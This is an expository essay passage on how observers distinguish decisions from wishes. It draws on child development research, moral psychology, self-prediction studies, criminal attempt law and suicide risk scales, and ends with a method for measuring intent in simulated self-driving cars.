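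In contrast, Broekhof and her co-authors found no difference between autistic and other children on their version of Meltzoff's task. Autistic children with an average age of four and a half completed an average of 2.30 of the three actions an adult had tried and failed to do, and other children of the same age completed 2.31. If Williams and Happé are right that this task requires only an understanding of desire, the results are compatible. Autistic children may recognize what an adult wants as easily as other children do but still have more trouble, on average, saying what someone meant to do.

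### Why so late?

One explanation is that young children lack the concept of intention. Josef Perner has argued that to understand an intention as distinct from a desire, a child has to understand that people act on their own picture of the world, which may be wrong. Children usually begin to pass tests of false belief at four or five. In the shooting game, no four-year-old passed the intention test but failed the false-belief test. However, 14 of the 17 who passed the false-belief test failed the intention test, so understanding false beliefs can't be enough. Schünemann and colleagues similarly found that children's judgements of intention improved with age only among those who reliably understood the character's mistake.

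Language probably explains some of the errors. A young child may take "Which one did you mean to shoot?" as "Which one did you want?". In an earlier version of the drawing task by Russell, Hill and Franco (2001), three-year-olds did as well as four-year-olds when asked what they had *thought* they were drawing, but worse when asked what they had *meant* to draw. The difficulty could lie in the word "meant" or in the concept of intention. The pirate stories are evidence against wording as the main obstacle for older children, since Blomberg and colleagues asked only about the pirate and the wind and still found that children learn the distinction at five or six.

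The evidence on memory and self-control is mixed. Schünemann and her co-authors measured verbal ability, working memory and the ability to suppress a response in 85 children aged three to seven, and none of these explained why older children did better. But few of the children did well on the task, which made a link hard to detect. Six-year-olds did well when the experimenter reminded them what the character believed, so they presumably had the concept already but failed to apply it unaided. Four- and five-year-olds did no better than chance even with the reminder, and may have lacked something more basic.

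All three explanations concern tasks in which the agent has already settled on a can, door or toy and the child has to say which one. Lisa has to judge whether Brian has decided at all. A five-year-old who remembers which colour she chose might still not see that a person can want a puppy for years without deciding to get one. To test this, an experimenter could tell children about two girls who want a puppy equally badly, one of whom has decided to get one on Saturday, and ask which girl will still go to the shelter if a friend invites them both to the beach.

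## Where observers go wrong

Most adults have the concept of a decision that young children seem to lack, but they can still misapply it. Lisa would make an error of classification if she took Brian's wish to propose for a decision, or his decision for a wish. If she saw correctly that he had decided but was too sure that he would propose, she would make an error of prediction. Errors of prediction are easier to study because researchers can wait and see what the agent does, whereas they have no comparable way to check whether he had decided.

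### Reading a decision into a wish

People who read that a character wants something tend to expect the character to act on it. In *Eye Movements Reveal How Readers Infer Intentions From the Beliefs and Desires of Others*, Matthew Haigh and Jean-François Bonnefon measured how quickly this expectation forms. They tracked readers' eyes during short stories that gave a character's beliefs and desires and then described what the character did. When readers slow down or look back, the text has probably contradicted something they expected.

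Readers quickly inferred an intention from a character's desire, even when the character's beliefs gave no grounds for it. Suppose a man wants to get rid of his cold but doesn't believe the tablets in his cupboard work. A reader who considers only his desire will expect him to take the tablets and have trouble with a sentence in which he leaves them there.

The effect changed as people read on. At first it depended only on the character's desire. Soon afterwards the character's belief began to matter, and readers partly corrected themselves, but later in the text the effect again depended only on the desire. The researchers suggest that readers suppress an inference that the character's beliefs don't support, but that this may take effort they don't consistently keep up.

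*Conditional sentences create a blind spot in theory of mind during narrative comprehension* (Haigh and Bonnefon, 2015) reports a companion experiment in which 32 students each read 24 stories. In one, Jayne says that having oysters will make her either very happy or very ill, and then decides to order or avoid them. The table gives the average time, in milliseconds, from when readers' eyes first reached the words about her choice until they moved past them, including any time spent looking back.

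| What the oysters will do | Jayne orders them | Jayne avoids them |
|---|---|---|
| Make her happy | 948 | 1,234 |
| Make her ill | 949 | 1,009 |

Comparisons are fair within each column, where the words about her choice are the same. Readers took 225 milliseconds longer when Jayne avoided oysters she would have enjoyed than when she avoided oysters that would have made her ill. But they read just as quickly when she ordered oysters that would make her ill as when she ordered ones she would enjoy. Haigh and Bonnefon think this is because the words "if I have oysters" lead readers to expect that she will have them, whatever the consequences. Readers did show signs of a delayed reaction in the next sentence. So people may be slower to take account of what someone wants to avoid, such as the refusal Brian dreads, than of what that person hopes to get.

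These are errors of classification only if readers thought the character had decided. A pause shows that something was unexpected, but a reader could expect Jayne to order oysters without believing she had already decided to. Readers may also have relied on what they know about stories, where wishes lead to action more often than in everyday life because writers seldom mention a wish that leads nowhere.

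### How blame affects the judgement

A person's moral opinion of an act affects whether they call it intentional. Knobe and Burra report figures for two versions of a story in which a company chairman's programme either harms or helps the environment. Each participant answered one question, either whether the effect was the chairman's intention or whether he brought it about intentionally. The table shows how many said yes.

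| Effect on the environment | "Intention" | "Intentionally" |
|---|---|---|
| Helped | 0% | 20% |
| Harmed | 29% | 87% |

The gap between the answers was even wider when the philosopher Hugh McCann put both questions about the harmful programme on the same questionnaire. Eighty percent said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and 12 percent said that it was his intention to harm it.

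Knobe and Burra argue that people judge someone's *intention* by what they think is in his mind, but when they judge whether he acted *intentionally*, they also consider whether the act was good or bad. In Knobe's chairman experiment, the chairman cares only about profit, whether his plan harms the environment or helps it. So if people call the harm intentional, a researcher can't conclude that they think he had decided on it. Many experiments on moral judgement ask only about "intentionally", so their results don't show whether observers mistake wishes for decisions.

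This is easy to overlook in English because "intentionally" looks so much like "intention". Knobe and Burra point out that the two words aren't related as "lovingly" is to "love". Someone who does something lovingly does it in the manner of a person who feels love, but a person can knock over a vase intentionally while doing everything possible to make it look like an accident. In Hindi, the corresponding adverb, *jaan-bujhkar*, comes from the word for "know". Knobe and Burra gave the story in Hindi to 61 students at Princeton and Yale. Of those who got the question with this adverb, 75 percent applied it to the harm and 14 percent to the help, much as English speakers use "intentionally". But the students lived in an English-speaking country, which may have influenced how they used the Hindi word.

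Moral views may also influence judgements of intention. The figure for "intention" rises from 0 percent in one version to 29 percent in the other, though it should be the same in both if only the chairman's state of mind mattered. Perhaps some participants wanted to blame him and had no other question they could use to do so. McCann's lower figure of 12 percent fits this explanation, since his participants could express disapproval by answering "yes" to the other question.

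Observers also differ in which part of an agent's state of mind they weigh. In *Construal level and free will beliefs shape perceptions of actors' proximal and distal intent*, Plaks and Robinson (2015) distinguish two kinds of intent that usually occur together. An agent has *distal intent* if he has his larger goal in mind while acting, and *proximal intent* if he performs the act itself with awareness and control. In Chisholm's example, a nephew who accidentally runs over his uncle while thinking about killing him has only distal intent.

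In the first study, 149 Canadian students read a story about a man who wants to kill a woman and plans to drown her. Half read about Alex and Linda, and half about Igor and Svetlana in Russia. The researchers varied the setting because psychologists have found that people think more abstractly about distant events, focusing more on aims than on details. The students rated how responsible and blameworthy the killer was and how intentionally he acted, and the researchers averaged the answers into a score from 0 to 6.

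When the woman died by accident while the man had killing her in mind, the average was 5.68 for the Russian and 4.34 for the Canadian. When he deliberately pulled the rope that killed her but wasn't thinking of killing her at that moment, the averages were 4.06 and 4.67, a difference that could be due to chance. So the students gave more weight to the larger goal when the man was far away. Changing the country might also have brought in stereotypes about Russians.

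The second study avoided this problem by measuring how abstractly 466 Americans usually think. An abstract thinker, for example, might describe reading as "gaining knowledge", and a concrete thinker as "following lines of print". In one scenario, Jane's football team needs a goal and she aims for the net, but her shot goes wide and bounces in off a defender. The more abstractly participants tended to think, the more credit they gave her. How abstractly they thought made no difference to the credit they gave when she aimed a pass at a teammate and it went into the net. In two further studies, people who believed more strongly in free will gave more weight to whether the agent controlled the act.

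These differences concern responsibility for something that has already happened. Alex wants to kill Linda and has a plan in every version, so nobody had to judge whether he had decided. A cousin who hears about Brian from abroad might likewise think about his goal and pay little attention to whether he has done anything to reach it, but the experiments don't test that.

### Behaviour meant for an audience

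An agent can also deliberately mislead an observer about whether he has made a decision. Brian might talk about weddings in front of Lisa to keep her hopeful, although he has decided nothing. To avoid being misled, she has to consider how he wants to appear as well as what he wants.

Btesh, Wu and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Action understanding with presentational goals*, showed 100 Americans 16 picture stories about characters called Red, Green and Purple. Each story first shows whether Red and Green prefer apples or oranges. Red then picks a fruit before Green does, once while Purple is away and once while Purple is watching. Participants rated how Red feels about Green, how much Red cares what Purple thinks, and what Red wants Purple to think.

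In one story, Red and Green both prefer apples. Red takes the only apple when Purple is away but leaves it for Green when Purple is watching. Participants inferred that Red wanted to seem fond of Green but were unsure whether Red really was. In another story, Red leaves the apple for Green in private but takes it in front of Purple. Participants concluded that Red liked Green and wanted to hide it.

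The researchers extended inverse planning to explain these answers. In their model, Red chooses a fruit according to

U = U_personal + U_social + U_presentational

The first term is how much Red likes the fruit, and the second is how much Red cares about what is left for Green. The third is

U_presentational = −δ × D(what Purple will believe, what Red wants Purple to believe)

where D measures the gap between the two beliefs and δ is how much Red cares about closing it. If Purple is away, Red's choice can't change what Purple believes, so the third term is the same for both fruits and has no effect. An observer can therefore learn about δ only by seeing what Red does in front of Purple.

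The model's predictions correlated with participants' average answers at 0.88 for Red's feelings about Green and 0.96 for what Red wanted Purple to think. For how much Red cared, the correlation was only 0.52. It rose to 0.97 after the researchers made two unplanned changes, one of which assumed that some participants just checked whether Red chose differently in front of Purple. A simpler statistical model, based only on features such as which fruits Red took, predicted the averages about as well but was worse at predicting how much the answers varied. So the experiment shows that people allow for staging, but it is less clear that they do so using the model's full calculation.

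Participants also had an advantage over Lisa because they saw what Red did when Purple was away. Lisa is in Purple's position. She sees how Brian behaves in front of her, but doesn't know whether he behaves differently elsewhere unless his friends tell her. She can give more weight to acts that would be hard to fake, but Btesh and colleagues did not test how well people detect staging when they see only the watched behaviour. Their stories were also about whether one character likes another, not whether anyone has made a decision.

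In an experiment reported in *Taking others for granted*, Btesh, Lagnado and Gerstenberg (2025) found that people made less effort to signal good intentions when they thought their partner already trusted them or was unlikely to change their mind. Agents may therefore be most likely to stage their behaviour for an observer who is still unsure, like Lisa.

Brian could also be hiding a decision. Many people want a proposal to be a surprise, so a man who has bought a ring might change the subject whenever marriage comes up. If Lisa thinks he would do this, his silence should hardly make her think it less likely that he has decided.

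### Why the agent is not always the better forecaster

People tend to rely too heavily on their current intentions when they predict their own behaviour. *On the psychology of self-prediction* (Poon, Koehler and Buehler, 2014) describes experiments from 2006 in which Koehler and Poon showed this. So although Brian presumably knows whether he has decided to propose, his advantage over Lisa in predicting whether he will may be smaller than it seems.

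In one study, students estimated how likely they were to give blood at a campus clinic about two weeks later. Students with stronger intentions gave higher estimates, but actual donations rose much less steeply with intention, and only 20 percent of the students gave blood. In another study, participants predicted whether they would take part in an online survey for a student's project. Those told that their help was crucial reported stronger intentions and made higher predictions than those told only that it would be useful, but they were not much more likely to take part. A reminder just before the survey hardly changed the predictions but substantially increased participation.

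Poon and colleagues then interviewed shoppers leaving a hardware store with supplies for a home or garden project. The 130 they reached again had given themselves, on average, a 92 percent chance of finishing within 30 days, and 75 percent said they had finished. Of the 87 who had been 100 percent certain, 13 didn't finish. Asking shoppers to think about possible obstacles first did not reliably lower their predictions.

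Observers often predict people's behaviour better than those people do themselves. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) reviews studies in which people predicted their own behaviour and that of their peers. The table compares these predictions with what people did.

| Act | Prediction for self | Prediction for peers | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
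| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in a laboratory game | 84% | 64% | 61% |

Peers were also too optimistic, but much less so than people predicting their own behaviour. The two groups were about equally good at predicting which people would vote, as opposed to how many. In one voting study, predictions correlated with behaviour at 0.51 when people predicted for themselves and 0.48 when a peer predicted from five pieces of information about them.

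In Helzer and Dunning's (2012) experiments on exam scores and a laboratory task, people predicting their own exam score gave more weight to the score they were aiming for, while people predicting someone else's gave more weight to that person's earlier results. The observers' predictions were less optimistic and more accurate. But a student can't simply decide on an exam score, so past results may matter more there than for a proposal.

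Most of the acts in Dunning's table also make a person look good, which may have encouraged people to predict that they would do them. The bias seems to vary between cultures. At a summer school on Mallorca, British children gave away far fewer sweets than they had predicted, while Spanish children's predictions were about right.

If Brian sincerely tells Lisa's brother that he will definitely propose by June, Lisa should therefore conclude that he has probably decided to propose, but she should be less sure that he will do it by June. To judge that, it would help to know how often he has carried out similar plans on time.

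An agent knows his own doubts better than an observer does. According to Dunning, people see their own anxiety and ambivalence but not other people's, and often consider themselves more indecisive than others. This could also lead observers to mistake a wish for a decision. For example, if Lisa doesn't see Brian wavering, she may assume that he has made up his mind.

### Decisions that people don't carry out

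An observer who classifies an agent correctly can still be wrong about what the agent will do, because agents fail to carry out many of their intentions. Prestwich (2015) reports an analysis by Paschal Sheeran that combined 422 studies of 82,107 people and found that intentions explained 28 percent of the variance in behaviour, a correlation of about 0.53. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* cites reviews with lower figures, between 18 and 23 percent. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) pooled 92 studies of exercise and found a correlation of 0.41, or about 17 percent of the variance.

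To find what share of people fail to do what they intend, which these percentages do not measure, researchers divide the number who intended to act but did not by the number who intended to act. *Beyond the cross‐section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which 46 percent of people who intended to be physically active were not.

Changing people's intentions also has a limited effect on their behaviour. Prestwich describes an analysis of 47 experiments in which a medium-to-large change in intentions led to only a small-to-medium change in what people did.

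Some of the gap between people's stated intentions and their behavior may come from how researchers measure intentions. Participants typically rate how much they agree with a statement such as "I intend to exercise five times a week." Someone who ticks "slightly agree" might only wish to exercise. If so, the researchers have mistaken a wish for a decision and counted some people as failing to carry out decisions they never made.

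The studies by Poon and colleagues hint at this. Besides studying the shoppers, the researchers telephoned people and asked each to name something they were *hoping* to do within three months but had not started or scheduled. Of the 266 they reached again, only 31 percent had done it, compared with 75 percent of the shoppers. The shoppers had already bought supplies, which is the kind of early investment that Malle and Knobe consider a sign of commitment. But the two groups also had different projects and deadlines, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from having decided.

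A systematic review, *What Predicts the Physical Activity Intention-Behavior Gap?*, found that the link between intending to exercise and exercising depends partly on how stable the intention is, how committed the person is to it, and how little it conflicts with other goals. Bratman would expect a real decision to have all of these features. An observer who looks for them may therefore get better both at telling decisions from wishes and at predicting what the agent will do.

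Group figures can still mislead Lisa about one person. Jekauc and colleagues note that a correlation across many people may not hold within any one of them, since someone may exercise out of habit on days when they hardly intend to. In one study they cite, about half of the variation in intentions to be active came from individuals' intentions changing over time, and in another the figure for daily intentions was 71 percent. So an intention that Lisa correctly identifies on Monday may be gone by Thursday.

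Because decisions lapse, an observer also shouldn't conclude too quickly that someone who did nothing had never decided. Suppose Lisa thinks it equally likely that a friend had decided to take up running or only wished to. She takes the figure of 46 percent for lapsed decisions and guesses that 85 percent of people who only wish to run never start. If the friend never runs, the probability that she had decided is

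(0.5 × 0.46) / (0.5 × 0.46 + 0.5 × 0.85) ≈ 0.35

If the 46 percent includes many people who had only wished to exercise, real decisions lapse less often than that, and Lisa can infer more from the friend's inaction. With a lapse rate of 30 percent, for example, the probability would be about 0.26.

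## How courts and clinicians separate intent from wishing

Courts and clinicians have written down tests for telling intent from wishing that everyday observers leave vague. Lisa can wait to see whether Brian proposes, but a court trying a man for attempted robbery can't see whether he would have gone through with it, because the police stopped him first. A clinician who thinks a patient may be suicidal must not wait to find out.

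Criminal law has to separate intent from wishing because merely thinking about a crime is not a crime. According to Robinson and Darley (1995), in *Justice, Liability, and Blame*, lawmakers don't want to punish someone who would never have committed the crime, but they want the police to be able to step in before anybody gets hurt. They therefore need a point at which preparation becomes a criminal attempt. To convict someone of an attempt, a court must find both that he intended the crime and that he had passed this point.

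### Three tests of an attempt

In 1924 Arthur Barker stood trial in New Zealand for attempted indecent assault. The New Zealand Herald (1924) reported that he had written to a boy and gone to meet him, but the boy's father had seen the letter, and a detective and a policeman confronted Barker at the meeting. Barker admitted that he had intended to commit an offence. His lawyer argued that an intention alone is not a crime.

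On appeal, Justice Salmond applied a test he had proposed in a 1902 textbook, which lawyers call the unequivocality test. The judgment, quoted in the New Zealand law review note *Proximity in Criminal Attempts*, requires the defendant's acts to be "sufficient in themselves to declare and proclaim the guilty purpose". Anyone applying the test must set aside any confession and consider what the acts alone would show. The Court of Appeal upheld Barker's conviction, but according to the New Zealand Herald's *A Technical Offence* (1924), the sentencing judge called the offence purely technical and gave him a year's probation.

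Applying the test, later courts found no attempt even when other evidence showed criminal intent. An elderly man invited a child into his hut, and the court found no attempt because the invitation could have been innocent, although other evidence proved that it wasn't. Another man admitted climbing into a stranger's car to steal the battery, but this was not an attempt either, because people climb into cars for many reasons. When the law review note appeared, Parliament was considering a bill to drop the requirement. In *Justin Ames Johnston v R*, a New Zealand court later held that often only the intention shows an apparently innocent act to be criminal.

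In *People v. Rizzo* (Crane, 1927), New York's highest court overturned Charles Rizzo's conviction for attempted robbery, though it had no doubt that he would have committed the robbery if he had got the chance. Rizzo and three other men, two of them armed, planned to rob a man who would be carrying a payroll of about $1,200. They drove to the bank and several building sites looking for him, but police arrested them before they found him. Under the court's "dangerous proximity" test, an act is an attempt only if it comes so near to the crime that the crime would probably have followed if nobody had interfered. The court held that the men had not come that close because they had not found the man they planned to rob. A lower court in the same case had taken the opposite view, reasoning that Rizzo had done everything in his power and failed only because the detectives were alert.

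The Model Penal Code, a model statute that many American states have drawn on, usually places the line earlier. It requires a "substantial step" towards the crime that is "strongly corroborative of the actor's criminal purpose". Open Casebook's *Model Penal Code (MPC) 5.01 Criminal Attempt* reproduces the Code's examples, which include lying in wait or searching for the victim, scouting the scene, and possessing tools made specially for the crime. *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code* quotes the official commentary, in which the drafters say they were concerned less with how dangerous the conduct was than with the person's disposition to commit the crime.

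The outcome of Rizzo's case depends on the test. Under Salmond's test, a court has to imagine an onlooker who knows nothing of the plan and sees four men, two with pistols, driving from a bank to one building site after another. They are plainly up to something, but they might be looking for a man who owes them money or one they want to beat up. The acts alone don't show that they intend a robbery, so there is probably no attempt. There is certainly none under Crane's test. A jury could convict under the Code, because searching for the victim is one of its listed examples and, together with the guns and the plan, strongly supports the conclusion that the men meant to rob him.

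Salmond's test and the Code's both treat the defendant's act as evidence that he had made up his mind. For Salmond, the act must prove the intention by itself, while under the Code it only has to support whatever else the jury knows, such as a confession. Crane took the intention as proved, and his test concerns how close the defendant came to committing the crime, since a man can be fully decided on a robbery and still be far from carrying it out.

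The New Zealand note argues that all attempt law should work like this because intent "remains a constant factor" between the decision and the crime, so only the physical acts can show how near the crime is. This is unconvincing because many decisions lapse. A man who has carried guns around the city all day has also given better evidence than he had at breakfast that his decision will last until evening. The note mentions the philosopher Jensen's proposal to measure an attempt by how far the intent has "hardened", which is closer to what Malle and Knobe mean by commitment.

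### Why talk wasn't enough

*United States v. Gladish* shows how a court treated a man who talked a great deal about what he would do but took no step toward doing it. Gladish, 35, had sexual conversations in a chat room with a government agent posing as a 14-year-old girl. The "girl" agreed to have sex with him, and he discussed travelling to meet her in a couple of weeks, but they made no arrangements. A jury convicted him of attempting to entice a minor, but a federal appeals court reversed the conviction in an opinion by Posner (2008).

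Posner reasons that most people who talk about committing a crime never act on it. If talk counted as a substantial step, a man who kept telling his friends that he was planning to rob a bank would be guilty of attempted bank robbery, even if he never did anything more. Posner writes that Gladish's messages were "equally consistent" with his getting all the satisfaction he wanted from the conversation itself. Taken literally, that gives the messages a likelihood ratio of 1, so the jury should have learned nothing from them about whether he had decided to meet her.

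Posner also lists steps that could have been enough: agreeing on a time and place, booking a hotel room, buying a present, or buying a bus or train ticket, "especially one that is nonrefundable". Malle and Knobe count such early investments as signs of commitment. A refundable purchase is weaker evidence, and Lisa ought to have the same doubt about the ring deposit. In the Seventh Circuit case *United States v. Baird* (2023), a man had sent similar messages to an agent posing as a child's father. He also agreed to bring the child sweets and drove to the address the agent gave him. Other agents found three packets of sweets in his car there, and he was convicted.

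Words can sometimes be the step, though. Posner distinguishes an earlier case in which a man called Goetzke wrote to a boy he already knew, flattering him and promising him a motorcycle if he came back to Montana. The crime consists of persuading, and from a distance Goetzke could hardly do more towards it than write persuasive letters. Promising the motorcycle advanced the crime in a way that announcing a bank robbery does not.

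The trial judge had barred a psychologist from testifying about the attempt. In Posner's view, the psychologist could not have told the jury that Gladish had no intention of having sex with the girl, but could have said that he was unlikely to act on such an intention. Posner gives the example of a smoker who sincerely intends to quit but almost certainly won't because his impulse control is so poor. This defence differs from the claim that Gladish was only fantasizing. If he was only fantasizing, it was wrong to classify him as having decided, but if he had decided and would have backed out, it was wrong to predict that he would act. Posner calls Gladish's messages "hot air", a phrase that covers both cases.

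### Where lay people draw the line

Robinson and Darley gave people a story about a locksmith who decides to rob a coin shop where he once worked on the safe. He gets further in each successive version, and they matched most of the versions to legal tests. Participants chose his punishment on a scale where 0 meant none, 2 meant two weeks in prison, 5 meant a year and 6 meant three years. They could also find him not liable, or liable but not deserving of punishment.

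| What the locksmith has done | Average punishment | Would not punish him |
|---|---|---|
| Only decided to do it | 1.46 | 77% |
| Gone to check that the safe is still there | 1.54 | 73% |
| Made a special tool to open it | 1.81 | 65% |
| Set off for the shop, where police stop him on the way | 1.88 | 62% |
| Started to crack the safe | 5.35 | 0% |
| Taken the coins home | 6.12 | 0% |

Checking on the safe is a substantial step under the Code, but participants barely distinguished it from merely deciding to commit the crime. Robinson and Darley conclude that the old dangerous proximity test best fits their participants' views.

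The jump in the table is real, but it spans several steps. Between setting off and cracking the safe, the locksmith has to reach the shop and get inside, and he isn't stopped at the door in any of the stories. The version meant to satisfy Salmond's test is also a doubtful example, because making a tool that opens safes looks like ordinary work for a locksmith. There were probably only 26 participants, since all the percentages are multiples of one twenty-sixth. Most were friends, relatives and neighbours of the law students who ran the study.

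A later study changes the picture. Robinson and Darley (1998), in *Objectivist vs. Subjectivist Views of Criminality*, asked 27 students and 21 people eligible for jury service about John, who wants to kill the prosecutor who ruined his father. When John had only got a gun, intending to go and find his victim, four of the 48 found him not liable and three more found him liable but would not punish him. The other 41 would have sent him to prison. But the average punishment was only 5.73, compared with 7.33 if someone stopped him as he aimed, 8.38 if he fired and missed, and 10.10 for the murder. So participants agreed with the Code about where crime begins, and disagreed with its general principle that an attempt is as serious as the completed offence. (The Code itself makes an exception for murder.)

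People may excuse the locksmith and imprison John because murder is much worse than theft, so they want the law to intervene sooner. Or getting a gun may be better evidence of a decision than looking at a safe. Both the crime and the step taken toward it differed between the two studies, so the results can't separate these explanations. A story in which John only checks where the prosecutor parks would help distinguish them.

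Darley, Sanderson and LaMantia (1996), in *Community Standards for Defining Attempt*, again found that the views of students and other residents fitted the older common law better than the Code. Participants lived in a state that follows the Code, where a person becomes liable for an attempt far earlier than they supposed. When asked about their state's law, they believed that it matched their intuitions.

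These participants read stories that stated whether the character had decided, from what Robinson and Darley call "the eye of God", so they did not have to work it out. Their answers are therefore evidence about when people want to punish a decision, and much weaker evidence about how people detect one. The answers about a change of heart may be the most relevant to detection. When the locksmith was about to crack the safe but took pity on the owner and left, 85 percent would not punish him, although nobody had excused him if police caught him at the safe. One possible reason is that his leaving made people doubt he was ever fully resolved. Yet 65 percent would not punish him even if he left because he saw a policeman, which is no reason to doubt his resolve. Most participants may just have cared that the coins were still in the safe.

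### What lawyers call intent

All three attempt tests apply in addition to a requirement that the defendant intended the crime. That requirement would already exclude people who only wish if lawyers used "intend" as other people do, but Malle and Nelson argue that they often don't. One legal textbook defines acting intentionally as having the conduct as one's "conscious object", which Malle and Nelson read as a definition of desire. Other legal uses of the word are closer to belief. An English judge, Lord Lane, said that jurors may infer that a man intended a death he knew to be practically inevitable, however little he wished for it. Malle and Nelson object that, by this reasoning, a dentist who knows that the treatment will hurt intends the pain.

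Malle and Nelson's main example is *Hyam v. DPP*, an English case from 1975. Mrs Hyam poured petrol through another woman's letter box and lit it, and the fire killed the woman's two daughters. She said she had only meant to frighten the mother into leaving town. When 20 groups of students discussed a version of the case, 16 concluded that she had not killed the girls intentionally. Malle and Nelson accept that her act was highly blameworthy and that a legislature could choose to call it murder, but they object to reaching that result by saying she intended the deaths.

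Malle and Nelson recommend that statutes and jury instructions use "intention" in its everyday sense and give new names to new legal concepts, as "recklessness" and "negligence" already do. An experiment by Vicki Smith suggests that jurors will otherwise keep applying the everyday concept whatever the judge tells them. The legal scholar Nicola Lacey doubts that a settled everyday concept exists to borrow, and points out that juries keep asking judges what intention means. Malle and Nelson reply that people seldom ask this outside court, so the legal setting may be confusing them. Both sides could be partly right. People might share a concept that works well for Brian and Lisa and still not know how to apply it to Mrs Hyam, who put lives at enormous risk without wishing to kill anyone.

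### Asking the patient

A clinician assessing suicide risk can't require a substantial step, because the aim is to help before there is one. The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which clinicians and drug trials use widely, therefore starts from what patients say about their own state of mind. The interviewer sorts suicidal thoughts into five levels:

| Level | What the patient reports |
|---|---|
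| 1 | A wish to be dead or not to wake up |
| 2 | General thoughts of ending their life |
| 3 | Thoughts that include how they might do it, with no intent to act |
| 4 | Some intent to act, with no specific plan |
| 5 | Some intent to act, with a plan at least partly worked out |

The scale's levels follow an order close to the one Malle and Knobe propose. A wish to be dead lacks action content because it is not about anything the patient would do. Action content appears at level 2 and intent at level 4. At level 5 the patient has also begun to reason about means, as Bratman would expect of someone who has decided. But the scale's "intent" is looser than a decision, since a patient with *some* intent belongs at level 4 even if still torn.

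Kelly Posner (the clinical researcher, not the judge) and colleagues tested the scale in three studies in *The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2011). The study most relevant to prediction followed 124 adolescents who entered treatment after attempting suicide. The worst level they had ever reached on the scale predicted whether they made another attempt during the study, and those at levels 4 and 5 had higher odds of doing so than the rest. This supports distinguishing suicidal thinking from intent, but it doesn't show that every step up the scale adds risk, or that the distinction works equally well for people who have never made an attempt.

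Evidence on suicide deaths mostly concerns whether people disclosed any suicidal thoughts, a cruder measure than which level they had reached. McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019) pooled this research in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*. About 41 percent of people who later died by suicide had expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed, compared with 14 percent of those who did not die by suicide. Disclosing such thoughts therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.41 / 0.14, or about 2.9, for later suicide. Not disclosing them has a ratio of 0.59 / 0.86, or about 0.7, so a "no" lowers the odds by less than a third.

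Some of those who said no were presumably hiding what they felt, perhaps for fear of being kept in hospital. Others may have answered truthfully and reached the decision later, since suicidal states can change within hours. The figures don't distinguish these groups, and only the first shows a failure to detect an existing intention. The figures also don't mean that most denials are false, because suicide is rare and nearly everyone who says no will not die by it. The great majority of those who say yes will not either. Among psychiatric patients who disclosed suicidal thoughts, about 4 percent later died by suicide. Many of the others will have received help because they spoke up, so their survival is not evidence that they didn't mean what they said.

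### Acts against avowals

Courts and clinicians would disagree about many people. Someone who tells a clinician that he has decided to end his life but has prepared nothing is at level 4 and needs help that day, while someone who tells a chat room that he has decided on a crime goes free if he has made no more preparation than that. A patient may also calmly deny any intent after weeks of putting her affairs in order. A clinician who went only by her answers would place her too low, but a judge used to looking for substantial steps would notice the preparations first.

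Much of the disagreement is about what a mistake costs, and not about what counts as evidence. Let *p* be the probability that the person has decided, *F* the harm of acting when he has not, and *M* the harm of doing nothing when he has. Acting does less harm on average when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which means when *p* is greater than F / (F + M). If convicting an innocent man is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only above 0.9. If missing a suicidal patient is 19 times as bad as giving extra care to someone who didn't need it, the clinician should act above 0.05. The numbers are invented, but with anything like them, both could look at the same person, agree that the chance he has decided is 0.3, and rightly do opposite things.

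Defendants and patients also have different reasons to mislead. A defendant gains by denying an intention, so a confession like Barker's is strong evidence, but it does not count under Salmond's test. A patient may fear the consequences of admitting suicidal intent, so an admission is more informative than a denial. In the Columbia interview, the interviewer asks about intent, but also about past attempts, attempts that the patient or somebody else broke off, and preparations such as writing a farewell letter. The patient usually answers these questions too, so someone determined to hide a decision can also hide the letter, unless the clinician talks to a relative who has seen it.

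## AI systems as the observed and as the observer

People who study an AI system can often run it again from the same starting point, change one fact and see whether it acts differently, which a jury can never do with a defendant. Sometimes they can also inspect its program. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, cites an English trial judge who told jurors that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" to see his intent, and points out that people can look inside an algorithm.

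Inspecting an AI system's internals helps an observer only if they contain something recognizable as an intention. Some older designs, such as the one Rao and Georgeff described, store intentions as explicit entries. Most current systems learn their behaviour from data and contain no such entries, so Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, tries to measure intention from behaviour.

### How hard an agent works for an outcome

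Suppose a self-driving car has hit a pedestrian. Let P_max be the probability of a collision if the car had done everything it could to cause one, and P_min the probability if it had done everything it could to avoid one. P_agent is the probability given how this car actually drives. The intention quotient is

ρ = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

A quotient of 1 means that the car drives as if it were trying to hit the pedestrian, and a quotient of 0 means that it avoids a collision as well as any car could. The denominator, which Cano Córdoba calls agency, measures how much the car's choices can change the probability of a collision. On ice, that probability might range only from 0.50 to 0.55. An observer could then infer very little from a quotient of 1, because even the most careful driver would have hit the pedestrian half the time.

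To judge a whole stretch of driving, Cano Córdoba averages the quotients, giving more weight to moments when the car had more agency. This is the same as dividing two sums:

ρ = Σ (P_agent − P_min) / Σ (P_max − P_min)

Cano Córdoba tried the method on three simulated drivers. The street has a slippery patch, and a parked truck hides a pedestrian at the crossing. One driver hits the pedestrian whenever it can, one ignores the pedestrian, and one is cautious. The method gives a verdict only if average agency is at least 0.5. In that case, a quotient of 0.75 or more counts as evidence of intent, and 0.25 or less as evidence against it.

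The accident alone was not enough to judge the first driver. Its quotient was 0.73, but its agency was only 0.18. Cano Córdoba therefore generated variations of the accident, with a drier road, a clear view or a less cautious pedestrian, until there was enough evidence or the total reached 100.

| Driver | Situations examined | Intention quotient | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it can | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
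| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

The method was never conclusive about the driver that ignores the pedestrian, which seems right for a driver that neither aims at people nor avoids them. The test shows that the method can recover what the programmer built into the drivers. Finding out whether people would judge the drivers the same way would take an experiment with human observers.

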